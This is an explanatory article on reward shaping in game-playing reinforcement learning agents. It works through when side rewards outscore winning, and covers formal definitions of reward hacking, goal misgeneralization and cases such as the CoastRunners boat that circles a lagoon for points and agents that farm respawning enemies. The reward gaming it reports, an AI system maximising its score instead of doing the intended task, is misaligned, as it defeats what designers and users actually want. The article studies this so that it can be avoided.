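# When side rewards outscore winning in game-playing AI agents

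## How game-playing agents are trained and what they are rewarded for

A game-playing agent is a computer program that learns a game by playing it. It usually learns through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts over many games towards the actions that bring a higher total. Researchers have used this method, often together with search, to build programs that beat champions at Go and poker, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*.

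Game-playing agents are trained with numbers called rewards, and designers decide what earns them. If only winning earns a reward, a beginner may win too rarely to learn from it. Designers therefore often add points for kills, resources, exploration or progress, which speed up learning. Sometimes these points add up to more than the reward for winning, and training then produces an agent that collects points and leaves the game unfinished.

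### A corridor, an enemy and an exit

In a simple invented game, an agent starts in cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor, and the exit is cell 10. An enemy in cell 5 blocks the way. At each step the agent can move left, move right or attack. Attacking from an adjacent cell kills the enemy, but another soon appears in the same place, so an agent that stays next to cell 5 can make a new kill every five steps. Walking into an enemy kills the agent. The game has no time limit. Its win condition, the outcome the designer wants, is reaching the exit.

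The state is the situation at a given step, which here means the agent's position and whether an enemy is in cell 5. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance, such as attacking nine times out of ten. An episode is one play of the game, from the start until the agent reaches the exit or dies. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. We start with a reward function that gives 10 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

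Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, averaged over many episodes where chance plays a part. Later rewards usually count for less. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the discounted return in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, as

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \cdots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more. The quickest win in the corridor takes ten steps: three to reach cell 4, one attack, and six to walk out. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the return is $10 \times 0.99^9$, or about 9.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is only 3.9, and with $\gamma = 0$ nothing beyond the next step counts at all.

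Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another interpretation of the discount factor, treating the game as if it had a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of ending at every step. A factor of 0.99 then corresponds to a game that lasts roughly a hundred steps. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to hurry. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises describes a maze robot that gets 1 point for escaping, with no discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains, because a slow escape has the same return as a quick one.

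### Why designers add side rewards

A reward given only for the final outcome is called sparse, because most steps earn nothing. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. It would sometimes get out of a ten-cell corridor, but most games worth training on are far longer. If winning takes thirty correct choices in a row, with three actions to choose from each time, random play succeeds about once in 200 trillion tries.

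Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that under a sparse reward, every failed attempt has the same return. This is the main difficulty in learning from such a reward. An agent that dies one cell from the exit scores zero, the same as an agent that never leaves the start, so it learns no more from the attempt. Even after a first lucky win, the learning algorithm has to work out which of the many actions mattered.

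The most direct remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for things other than the win condition to make learning faster. These are called auxiliary rewards or side rewards. In the corridor, the natural choice is a point per kill, since an agent must kill at least one enemy to reach the exit. An agent acting at random makes a first kill in half of its episodes, because in cell 4 an attack and a fatal step forward are equally likely. The learning algorithm therefore gets a usable signal from half of the episodes instead of only from the rare wins.

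Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. They say designers should use the reward to specify what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. Hints about how to achieve it belong elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy. This advice is easier to follow in chess than in many video games. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, one side's loss is the other's win, so wins occur from the start of training. An agent playing a long adventure game alone may take a million steps without winning.

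*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a study of reward sparsity, notes that naive reward shaping can change the definition of the task, so that the best policy under the new reward no longer does what the designer intended. Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to score.

### When neglecting the win pays more

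Suppose the corridor's designer now awards 1 point per kill and keeps the 10 points for the exit, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The table shows the return of three policies before and after the change.

| Policy | Exit reward only | Exit reward plus 1 per kill |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one enemy, then walk out | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Kill two enemies, then walk out | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Stay in cell 4 and kill every new enemy | 0 | 19.8 |

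If the agent is rewarded only for exiting, its best strategy is to leave at once. When kills also earn points, an agent that never leaves collects almost twice as much reward as one that wins quickly. Repeatedly collecting a side reward without trying to win is called farming.

The fault is that the reward function gives some policy that neglects the win a higher return than any policy that wins, including policies that farm for a while and leave later. In the corridor, right after every kill, walking out is worth 9.5 and staying for good is worth 19.6, so leaving never becomes the better choice.

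The fault here is in the reward function, before training begins, and not in the learning algorithm. The algorithm is designed to raise the return, so a better one would only learn to farm side rewards sooner. In the best-known real case, an agent playing the racing game CoastRunners drove its boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race. Some side rewards don't carry this risk. Potential-based shaping rewards only changes in a score assigned to each game state, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

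### Similar behaviour with other causes

An agent may collect points and ignore the goal because side rewards outscore winning, but software bugs, wrongly learned goals and stalled learning can all produce behavior that looks much the same. Each cause needs a different fix.

Some unintended rewards come from software bugs. Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues, in *Back to Basics* (2018), trained agents on the arcade game Q\*bert, whose hero hops between platforms. One agent completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the second round, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain why, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs. No designer intended those points, whereas the respawning enemy in the corridor works as its programmer meant it to, and only the reward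 for killing it is wrong.

Exploiting a bug is not sharply distinct from pursuing an overvalued side reward, because points from a bug count towards the return like any others. If a bug yields enough points, neglecting the win becomes the higher-scoring policy. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into agents that game the training signal and agents that break the intended limits of their environment, and they say that these categories overlap. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count both as behaviour that satisfies the letter of a task without the intended outcome. They argue that a simulator bug matters less in itself than the designer's false assumption that there was none. The distinction still matters to someone building a game agent, because fixing a bug means patching the game, while fixing an overvalued kill means changing the reward.

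An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, because in training that had always led to the coin.

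The CoinRun agent had no side reward to farm, and its return in the new levels was low. That distinguishes this failure from farming, in which an agent scores well under the reward it trained on. The remedy also differs. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, with no change to the reward. Even with no such levels in training, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

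The agent's behavior in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues looks even more like farming. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were two chests for every key in training, but two keys for every chest in the test. In the test, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys earned no reward, though an observer might guess that it earned too much.

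The hardest case to identify is a learner that stays stuck on side points although winning would earn more points. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, built games whose rewards lead an agent away from the best policy. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained reinforcement learning agents on four of them. In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two paths and cannot turn back. The near path offers coins at once, and the far path offers more coins later. Both lead to a win, so the choice affects only the score. The agents learned the better path on the two small levels. On the largest, the far path was still better, but the agents settled for the near coins and averaged 2 points, while one planning program averaged 4.

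Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows that too little exploration can look like a faulty reward. The example is a teaching tool with a five-by-five grid, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each ordinary step gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two pits end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. When a student changes that penalty to a reward of 5, the trained agent goes into the pits because it has explored too little, even though the reward still favours the goal. The goal is eight steps from the start and returns 6.38, while the shorter route into a pit takes four steps and returns about 4.0. If the pit reward is 20, the same route returns about 16.9 and is the best policy. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.77.

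Jueng separates the two cases by computing the best policy, which is easy with 25 cells but infeasible in most video games. A simpler check can rule out a faulty reward, though it can't confirm one. The reward is at fault only if farming earns a higher return than every winning policy, so finding one winning policy that earns more than farming shows that the learner is at fault instead.

### How the fault fits under reward hacking

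Researchers usually file all this under reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and the proxy, which is what the agent trains on. Reward hacking is what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with $J$ for the expected return, there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

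$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. This proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way. In the corridor, let the true reward be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Then walking out is $\pi$, farming is $\pi'$, and the true and proxy rewards are a hackable pair.

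Hackability is a much weaker condition than the fault. If the kill reward drops from 1 point to 0.1, farming returns about 2.0 and walking out at once returns 9.2, so the best policy wins and the fault is gone. The pair is still hackable, because the proxy also ranks farming above some policies that win more often. For example, a policy might attack the first enemy one time in ten and then walk on to the exit, but otherwise walk into the enemy and die. It wins a tenth of its games while farming wins none, yet its proxy return is only about 0.9, less than half of farming's.

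Skalse and colleagues prove that this is close to unavoidable. If the comparison covers all policies, including those that act partly by chance, a proxy that is not constant is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. They chose this strict standard because a learning algorithm may not find the best policy, and training may pass through or stop at any policy along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive, and argues that a good definition needs a threshold of true performance below which behaviour counts as hacking. In games, the win condition is a natural threshold, since the agent either meets it or does not. The fault in the corridor is that the policy scoring highest under the proxy does not meet the win condition.

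## When side points add up to more than a win

In the ten-cell corridor, staying to kill enemies earned about twice as much as leaving. A large enough reward for the exit would have made leaving the better choice. The required reward depends on how often the side reward comes, how far away the win is and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. A short formula gives the required reward for any game in which a side reward repeats and winning ends the game.

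### The break-even win reward

Suppose a side reward of $k$ arrives every $n$ steps for as long as the agent keeps collecting it. From here on, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$. The corridor table gave the first step's reward full weight, so returns here have one extra factor of $\gamma$. This factor scales every return equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

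The first payment is worth $k\gamma^n$, the second $k\gamma^{2n}$, and so on. Call the whole stream $F$, for farming:

$$F = k\gamma^n + k\gamma^{2n} + k\gamma^{3n} + \cdots$$

Multiplying this sum by $\gamma^n$ gives the same sum without its first term. So $F - \gamma^n F = k\gamma^n$, and

$$F = \frac{k\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

A win that pays $W$ at step $T$ is worth $\gamma^T W$. The agent also picks up some side reward on the way, worth $S$ in total, and after the win it earns nothing more. Winning therefore returns $S + \gamma^T W$. The break-even win reward, at which winning and farming give the same return, is

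$$W^* = \frac{F - S}{\gamma^T}.$$

A longer corridor gives more typical numbers. The agent can now kill an enemy every ten steps, and each kill is worth 1 point. A door opens after the fifth kill, and the exit is fifty steps beyond the door, so the quickest win comes at step 100. Enemies keep appearing as long as the agent stays by the door.

| Discount factor | Farming for ever | Five kills on the way | Weight on the win reward | Break-even win reward |
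|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.00003 | 103.87 |
| 0.98 | 4.47 | 2.84 | 0.13 | 12.27 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 3.74 | 0.37 | 15.63 |
| 0.999 | 99.45 | 4.85 | 0.90 | 104.55 |

The exit has to be worth more points than about 15.6 kills at $\gamma = 0.99$, and more than 104 kills at $\gamma = 0.999$.

The agent could also farm for a while and then leave, but this never helps. Both policies make the same first five kills, so the choice comes down to what happens afterwards: $F$ for staying, or $\gamma^{50}W$ for walking out. Making $j$ more kills before leaving returns

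$$(1-\gamma^{10j})\,F + \gamma^{10j}\,\gamma^{50}W,$$

which is a weighted average of the two. An average can't exceed the larger of the things it averages, so the best policy either leaves as soon as the door opens or never leaves.

Winning stops the agent from collecting more reward, which is easy to overlook because this effect isn't written into the reward function. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trace a failure of imitation learning to it in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. In the method they study, a second network scores how much each action resembles an expert's, and the agent gets the score as its reward. The scores are always positive, while the reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero, so finishing lowers the agent's total reward.

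Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but an agent can also step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an extra lap increases the total reward if the first move earns more than about 2% of what the final move earns. With a fully trained scoring network, the first move would earn about 63% of what the final move earns. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) analyze an agent that stops one move short of the goal and loops forever, alternating between a move that earns the reward and one that earns nothing. If the final move earns no more than any other expert move, looping is at least as good as finishing whenever $\gamma \geq 1-\gamma^2$, or when the discount factor is at least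 about 0.618. Game agents normally train with factors far above that.

### Why looking further ahead can make it worse

Suppose the designer sets the exit reward at 20 and trains with $\gamma = 0.99$. Winning returns 11.1 and farming 9.5, so the best policy is to win. The designer then raises $\gamma$ to 0.999, hoping the agent will plan better over long distances. Winning now returns 22.9, but farming returns 99.5.

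A higher discount factor $\gamma$ raises the value of both winning and farming side points, but the weight on a single win can't exceed 1, while the value of an endless stream of points can grow without limit. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, farming is worth roughly $k/(n(1-\gamma))$, so each tenfold cut in $1-\gamma$ makes it about ten times more valuable.

A short-sighted agent also needs a large reward for winning, because it heavily discounts an exit fifty steps away. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the break-even reward is about 104, nearly the same as at 0.999. The lowest break-even reward in this corridor is 12.2, at a discount factor of about 0.978. Raising the discount factor towards that value favours winning, but raising it further favours farming.

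Without discounting, an endless stream of positive reward has an infinite return, and no finite reward for winning can match it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem and tested it with rewards from people. Nineteen trainers had taught an agent the mountain car task, in which a simulated car must drive back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. They pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. Knox and Stone fitted a model to each trainer's key presses, then trained new agents on the 19 models at discount factors from 0 to 1.

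At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top within the 400-step limit. The same was true of 18 models at $\gamma = 0.99$. The agents at $\gamma = 1$ still collected more of the modelled reward per episode than the agents at $\gamma = 0$, which did far better at the task. The researchers watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going round in some kind of circuit. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment in total, so trainers seem to create such circuits easily.

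One weakness is that the 19 trainers had been teaching an agent that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for one that also counted future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in a small grid world, where people trained agents at the discount factor being tested. They report that heavy discounting worked better there too.

The extreme remedy is to set $\gamma$ to 0. *MONA* (2025) proposes this kind of short-sighted training to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Such an agent does not plan for a distant exit either, so whoever sets the rewards must look ahead and approve each step according to where it is likely to lead.

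### Time limits, step costs and enemies that stay dead

A time limit caps the number of kills an agent can make. If the long corridor closes after 200 steps, the cap is 20 kills. At $\gamma = 0.999$ their total discounted value is at most 18.0, compared with 99.5 without a limit, and the win reward needed to make leaving promptly better falls from 104.55 to 14.6.

The limit also makes a third policy attractive: farming until step 150, then reaching the exit just as time runs out. With an exit reward of 10, leaving promptly returns 13.9, farming to the end returns 18.0, and leaving at the last minute returns 22.0. An agent that leaves at the last minute gives up only the final five kills, so the best policy includes winning whenever the exit reward is above about 5.1. This is still a strange way to play, and it would not satisfy a designer who wanted quick wins.

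To learn that policy, the agent needs some way to tell how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues show this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) with a game in which the agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump into a trap, earning 1 point immediately but losing 1 point at every later step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn the best policy, which is to jump on the last step. For an agent that doesn't see it, the best feasible policy is never to jump. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that can neither see the clock nor count its kills can only leave promptly or stay for good, and at an exit reward of 10 it does better by staying.

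A time limit may also fail to cap the return at all. Many learning algorithms estimate a state's value by adding the reward just received to their own estimate of future reward from the next state, which is called bootstrapping. If the limit is part of the game, the estimate at the cut-off should be zero. If designers use the limit only to restart training from fresh positions, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm still include the reward it estimates would have followed. They trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. For a farming agent, this would be harmful because the algorithm would keep counting kills that the agent never gets to make.

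A small cost for every step works against farming more directly. If each step costs $c$, the break-even reward in the long corridor becomes

$$W^* = \frac{F}{\gamma^{50}} - \frac{c\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second term grows with foresight just as the first does. Farming earns 1 point every ten steps, so a penalty of 0.1 per step roughly cancels it. The break-even reward then falls to 5.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4.7 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and the large gap between them disappears.

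If the step penalty is too high, though, the agent will end the episode however it can, and in the corridor the quickest way is to walk into an enemy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a penalty of 0.2 per step, the exit has to be worth roughly 24 before winning beats dying at once, compared with the 15.6 it needed with no step penalty. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives both extremes for a small grid with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. The best policy avoids both exits if every step earns a positive reward, and generally heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one, if every step loses more than about 1.63. Jena and colleagues found the same in training. Agents with only negative rewards settled on poor policies in grid worlds where they could end the episode without completing the task, for instance by opening a door of the wrong colour.

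Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by letting a simulated robot arm stop losing points only when it reached a target. The arm lost 1 point at every step, and if it ran out of time, they moved it to a new starting position without resetting its score. It learned more slowly than an arm rewarded for getting closer, but in the end it reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version of the task and twice as fast on the harder one. Like any sparse reward, this works only if an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal, and they aimed for at least ten times in 20,000 steps.

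A designer can combine a step penalty with side rewards by giving the rewarded steps a smaller penalty than the others. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used a computer search to choose rewards for a chain of 60 states with a goal at the end. The search gave every intermediate state a negative reward, mostly rising towards the goal in a jagged pattern, and they explain that this keeps the intermediate rewards from becoming more attractive than the goal. No loop can then produce a net gain. In one of their simpler designs, an ordinary step had a reward of −1 and a subgoal had a reward of −0.7. That design was correct, but the agent learned more slowly with it than with no subgoals, so keeping side rewards safe does not guarantee that they help.

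The most thorough of these changes is to stop enemies from coming back. If the long corridor holds only 20 enemies, the agent can earn at most 20 points from kills. It may kill them all before leaving, but then the exit is the only reward left, and any positive win reward is enough to make it leave. This fails if time runs out first or if collecting the side reward makes winning impossible.

### A single bonus larger than the win

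An agent cannot farm a bonus that it can collect only once, however large the bonus is. If a treasure worth 30 points lies on the way to an exit worth 10, the agent takes the treasure and then leaves.

A large bonus becomes a problem when pursuing it puts the win at risk. Suppose the treasure, worth 30, is in a side room, and an agent that takes it dies on the way out nine times in ten. Ignoring discounting, the detour returns $30 + 0.1 \times 10 = 31$ on average, and going straight to the exit returns 10. The best policy therefore takes the treasure and wins only one game in ten. Failing to win loses the agent at most the win reward, so any bonus larger than that is worth taking, whatever the risk to the win. Researchers have used rewards of this size in the strategy game μRTS, where they have given agents 5 for a win and 7 for a combat unit.

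Making the win worth more than the bonus reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the bonus is worth $B$ and the win $W$, the agent will still accept a drop of up to $B/W$ in its chance of winning to collect the bonus. For example, with a treasure worth 5 and an exit worth 10, the agent will take any detour to the treasure that lowers its chance of winning by less than 50 percentage points. This agent is harder to spot than one that keeps farming bonuses, because it finishes its episodes and sometimes wins.

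### Rewarding a useful step as if it were the goal

Designers usually give side rewards for things that help towards a win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that in some games, a reward function produces the worst possible behaviour if it even slightly mixes up what is good in itself with what is good because of what it leads to.

They measure a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting. Let $r$ be the true reward and $r_*$ the highest average that any policy can achieve. The value of a state $s$ is how far the rewards from $s$ onwards exceed that average, in total, if the agent plays the best policy:

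$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r(S_t) - r_*\right) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

A state can therefore have a low reward and a high value, like a square next to the exit. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$, with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1, such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

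Here $k$ is a constant, not the side reward from earlier. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change which policies have the higher average, so $c$ and $k$ only allow for such differences. The important parameter is $\beta$, the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the proxy rewards value alone.

The example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and two actions, move and stay. Moving from the common state takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. It can stay in either of the first two states indefinitely. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large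 number $M$ at the terminal goal.

Suppose $M = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1/50$, and the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where the proxy gives 1 instead of −1.

| State | True reward | Value, counted from the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.6 | 20 |

An agent that always moves spends on average 50 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, then starts again. Its true reward per step is $(20-1)/52$, or about 0.37, which is the highest possible average. Its proxy reward per step is $(20+1)/52$, or about 0.40. An agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there gets a proxy reward of 1 at every step, so staying is the best policy under the proxy. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest average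 any policy can have.

The proxy in the table has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10, and with these numbers anything above 0.072 would also make staying at the instrumental goal score higher than moving. Such a small error matters because an agent can spend all its time at the instrumental goal but at most one step in 52 at the terminal goal, so a small error in the instrumental goal's reward outweighs a large reward at the terminal goal. The problem goes away if the wait is shorter. With $\varepsilon = 1/15$, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and moving earns a proxy reward of 1.24 per step, which is more than staying earns.

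The better choice for proxy return also depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards, although there is no discounting in the paper. For an agent at the instrumental goal with a discount factor of 0.9, the proxy return is 21.7 for moving on and 10 for staying. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 59.6 for moving on and 100 for staying.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes the example for these three states. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however small, if the proxy always conflates reward and value at least that much, then with a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$, every policy that is best under the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof shows that $M > 9/\beta_*^2$ and $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ are sufficient. For $\beta_* = 0.1$, the first bound is $M > 900$, but these bounds are loose, since the worked example fails at $M = 20$.

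From this, Marklund and colleagues derive two conditions that make a game vulnerable. First, some states give a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states have high value and are easy to visit often, but give a true reward well below average. Many games meet both conditions. A win usually ends the episode, so the agent cannot repeat it, but it can keep returning to the door with the respawning enemies, which is on the way to the exit and worth nothing in itself.

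The paper's other two theorems concern rewards that a program learns from people's choices. In a common method, a person picks the better of two short clips of play, and the program searches for a reward function that explains the choices. This method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. But a person may well prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, and the paper models people who count the value of the final state along with the rewards.

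Theorem 2 covers pairs of single-move clips that start from the same state. The starting state gives both clips the same reward, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states where the clips end. The program treats the whole difference in value as a difference in reward. Given unlimited choices, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which means the program has completely conflated reward with value.

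Theorem 3 applies that learned reward to the three-state example. The best policy under it has a true average of −1 whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. At $\varepsilon = 1/50$ this threshold is only about 1.02, so almost any terminal goal worth reaching meets this condition. With longer clips, the learned reward would be a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that this also leads to severe misalignment, but they do not prove it.

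Theorem 1 covers only the paper's three-state example. The paper leaves a theorem for more complex games to future work, but suggests some Atari agents trained on learned rewards as likely instances. It also describes its definition of conflation as probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have since proved broader results about misspecified objectives, using a different approach. A designer can't use Theorem 1 to predict whether a particular game agent will farm side rewards. The break-even calculation is more useful for that, provided the designer knows which side rewards repeat and how quickly.

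## When the agent is trained on the game's own score

A designer can use the break-even calculation only after working out which rewards repeat and how quickly. This is harder with a game's built-in score, because somebody else wrote the rules for earning points.

The built-in score is still tempting because it comes with the game, changes far more often than the outcome does, and makes results comparable. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers can compare scores on the standard set of Atari games across publications. It also cites an advantage of challenges set by outsiders, which is that researchers can't tune them to suit their own methods.

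Game designers write scores for human players, who generally know that they are supposed to finish the race or beat the opponent. The score only has to make the attempt more interesting or measure how well it went. An agent trained on the score alone has no other indication of the game's goal.

### CoastRunners

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none directly for progress around the course. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what happened when OpenAI trained an agent on that score.

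OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Without finishing the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

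Clark and Amodei also say that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. If that is right, a better learning algorithm would also have learned to circle rather than finish normally, which suggests that the reward was at fault. The 20% figure alone would not show this, because people who are trying to win a race may skip some targets, so their average may be lower than the highest score a finisher could get. Clark and Amodei mention no points for finishing. If there were none, the three targets in the lagoon only had to bring in more points than the targets along the course.

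Clark and Amodei don't explain how they worked out the highest score for a normal finish. They also leave out the learning algorithm, the discount factor, the number of training runs, the raw scores and the number of human players. They don't give the length of an episode either, which matters because it limits how much the agent could earn by circling. They don't discuss whether the agent could have circled for most of an episode and then finished. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists OpenAI's post as the only report of the case (*Incident 65*).

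Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but they did not report testing this.

### StarCraft II and the Blizzard score

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players mine resources, build bases and armies, and fight until one of them has lost every building. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released software for training agents on it, with a choice of two rewards. One is given at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues call this the reward they really care about. The other is the change in the Blizzard score, which human players see only after the game.

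The Blizzard score adds up a player's current resources, researched upgrades, units and buildings, including those still under construction. Mining raises the score, losing units or buildings lowers it, and spending resources on a new unit leaves it unchanged. Destroying the enemy's army or winning the game adds nothing to it.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against the easiest built-in opponent, and games that reached the 30-minute limit counted as ties. They tried three neural network designs, with 100 settings for each, and ran every experiment for 600 million steps, or nearly seven years of continuous play at the game's fast speed.

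No agent learned to win a single game under either reward. The most successful agent trained on the game's outcome avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings into the air and moving them out of attack range. Most agents trained on the Blizzard score let their starting workers keep mining and built nothing more.

This resembles the lagoon case, and in theory the Blizzard score has a similar flaw, because it gives nothing for a win and a win ends the mining. An agent that maximised the score would have reason to defend its base but little reason to defeat an opponent that posed no threat. The trained agents are poor evidence for this, though, because they were not maximising the score either.

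Training a new worker doesn't lower the score, and the worker can then mine for the rest of the game. A high score therefore requires many more workers, but most of the agents never built them. They also failed to build them in a smaller game that could not be won, where the reward was the total resources collected in a limited time. Only the best agent with one of the three network designs learned to increase its income by building workers. It averaged 3,978, while the best agents with the other two designs averaged about 3,350. A novice human tester averaged 6,880 and a professional-level player 7,566.

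The agents probably learned to leave their workers alone simply because that is easy to learn early. An agent that acts almost at random keeps pulling its workers away from the minerals, so it scores more as soon as it stops interfering. Expanding the economy takes a longer series of correct actions. The agents trained on the outcome also failed to win, even though they had no side reward to distract them. The experiment can't show that mining outscored winning, because no agent ever won, and the agents mostly had not learned to mine well either.

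A better test needs agents that can win, such as those in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The researchers made the problem smaller by extracting common sequences of actions from expert games, so that an agent could order a whole construction job at once. Every eight seconds, a controller chose between a building policy and a fighting policy. On a small map, with rewards the researchers designed themselves, the best version won 93 of 100 games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

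When Pang and colleagues used the Blizzard score as the reward, they found that score and win rate were sometimes not proportional, especially against weak opponents. They say an agent trying to improve its score may ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and so miss its best chance to win. This comes closer than the 2017 results to showing side rewards outscoring winning, because the same kind of agent could win under other rewards. But they illustrate it with only one version of the agent, trained against the second-easiest opponent, and they don't compare the Blizzard scores of winning and non-winning policies. The agent may have held back because that scored more, or because it had not yet found a winning policy that scored even better.

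Parts of the score worked reasonably well when Pang and colleagues combined them with a reward for the outcome. In one version, the building policy's reward depended on idle time and on the value of its units and structures, and the fighting policy's reward depended on the value of what it destroyed. Both policies also got a final reward based on winning or losing, with a time penalty. This version did only slightly worse than their best one, which used counts of units and structures instead. Rewarding only the outcome worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly against a hard one.

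### Replacing the Blizzard score

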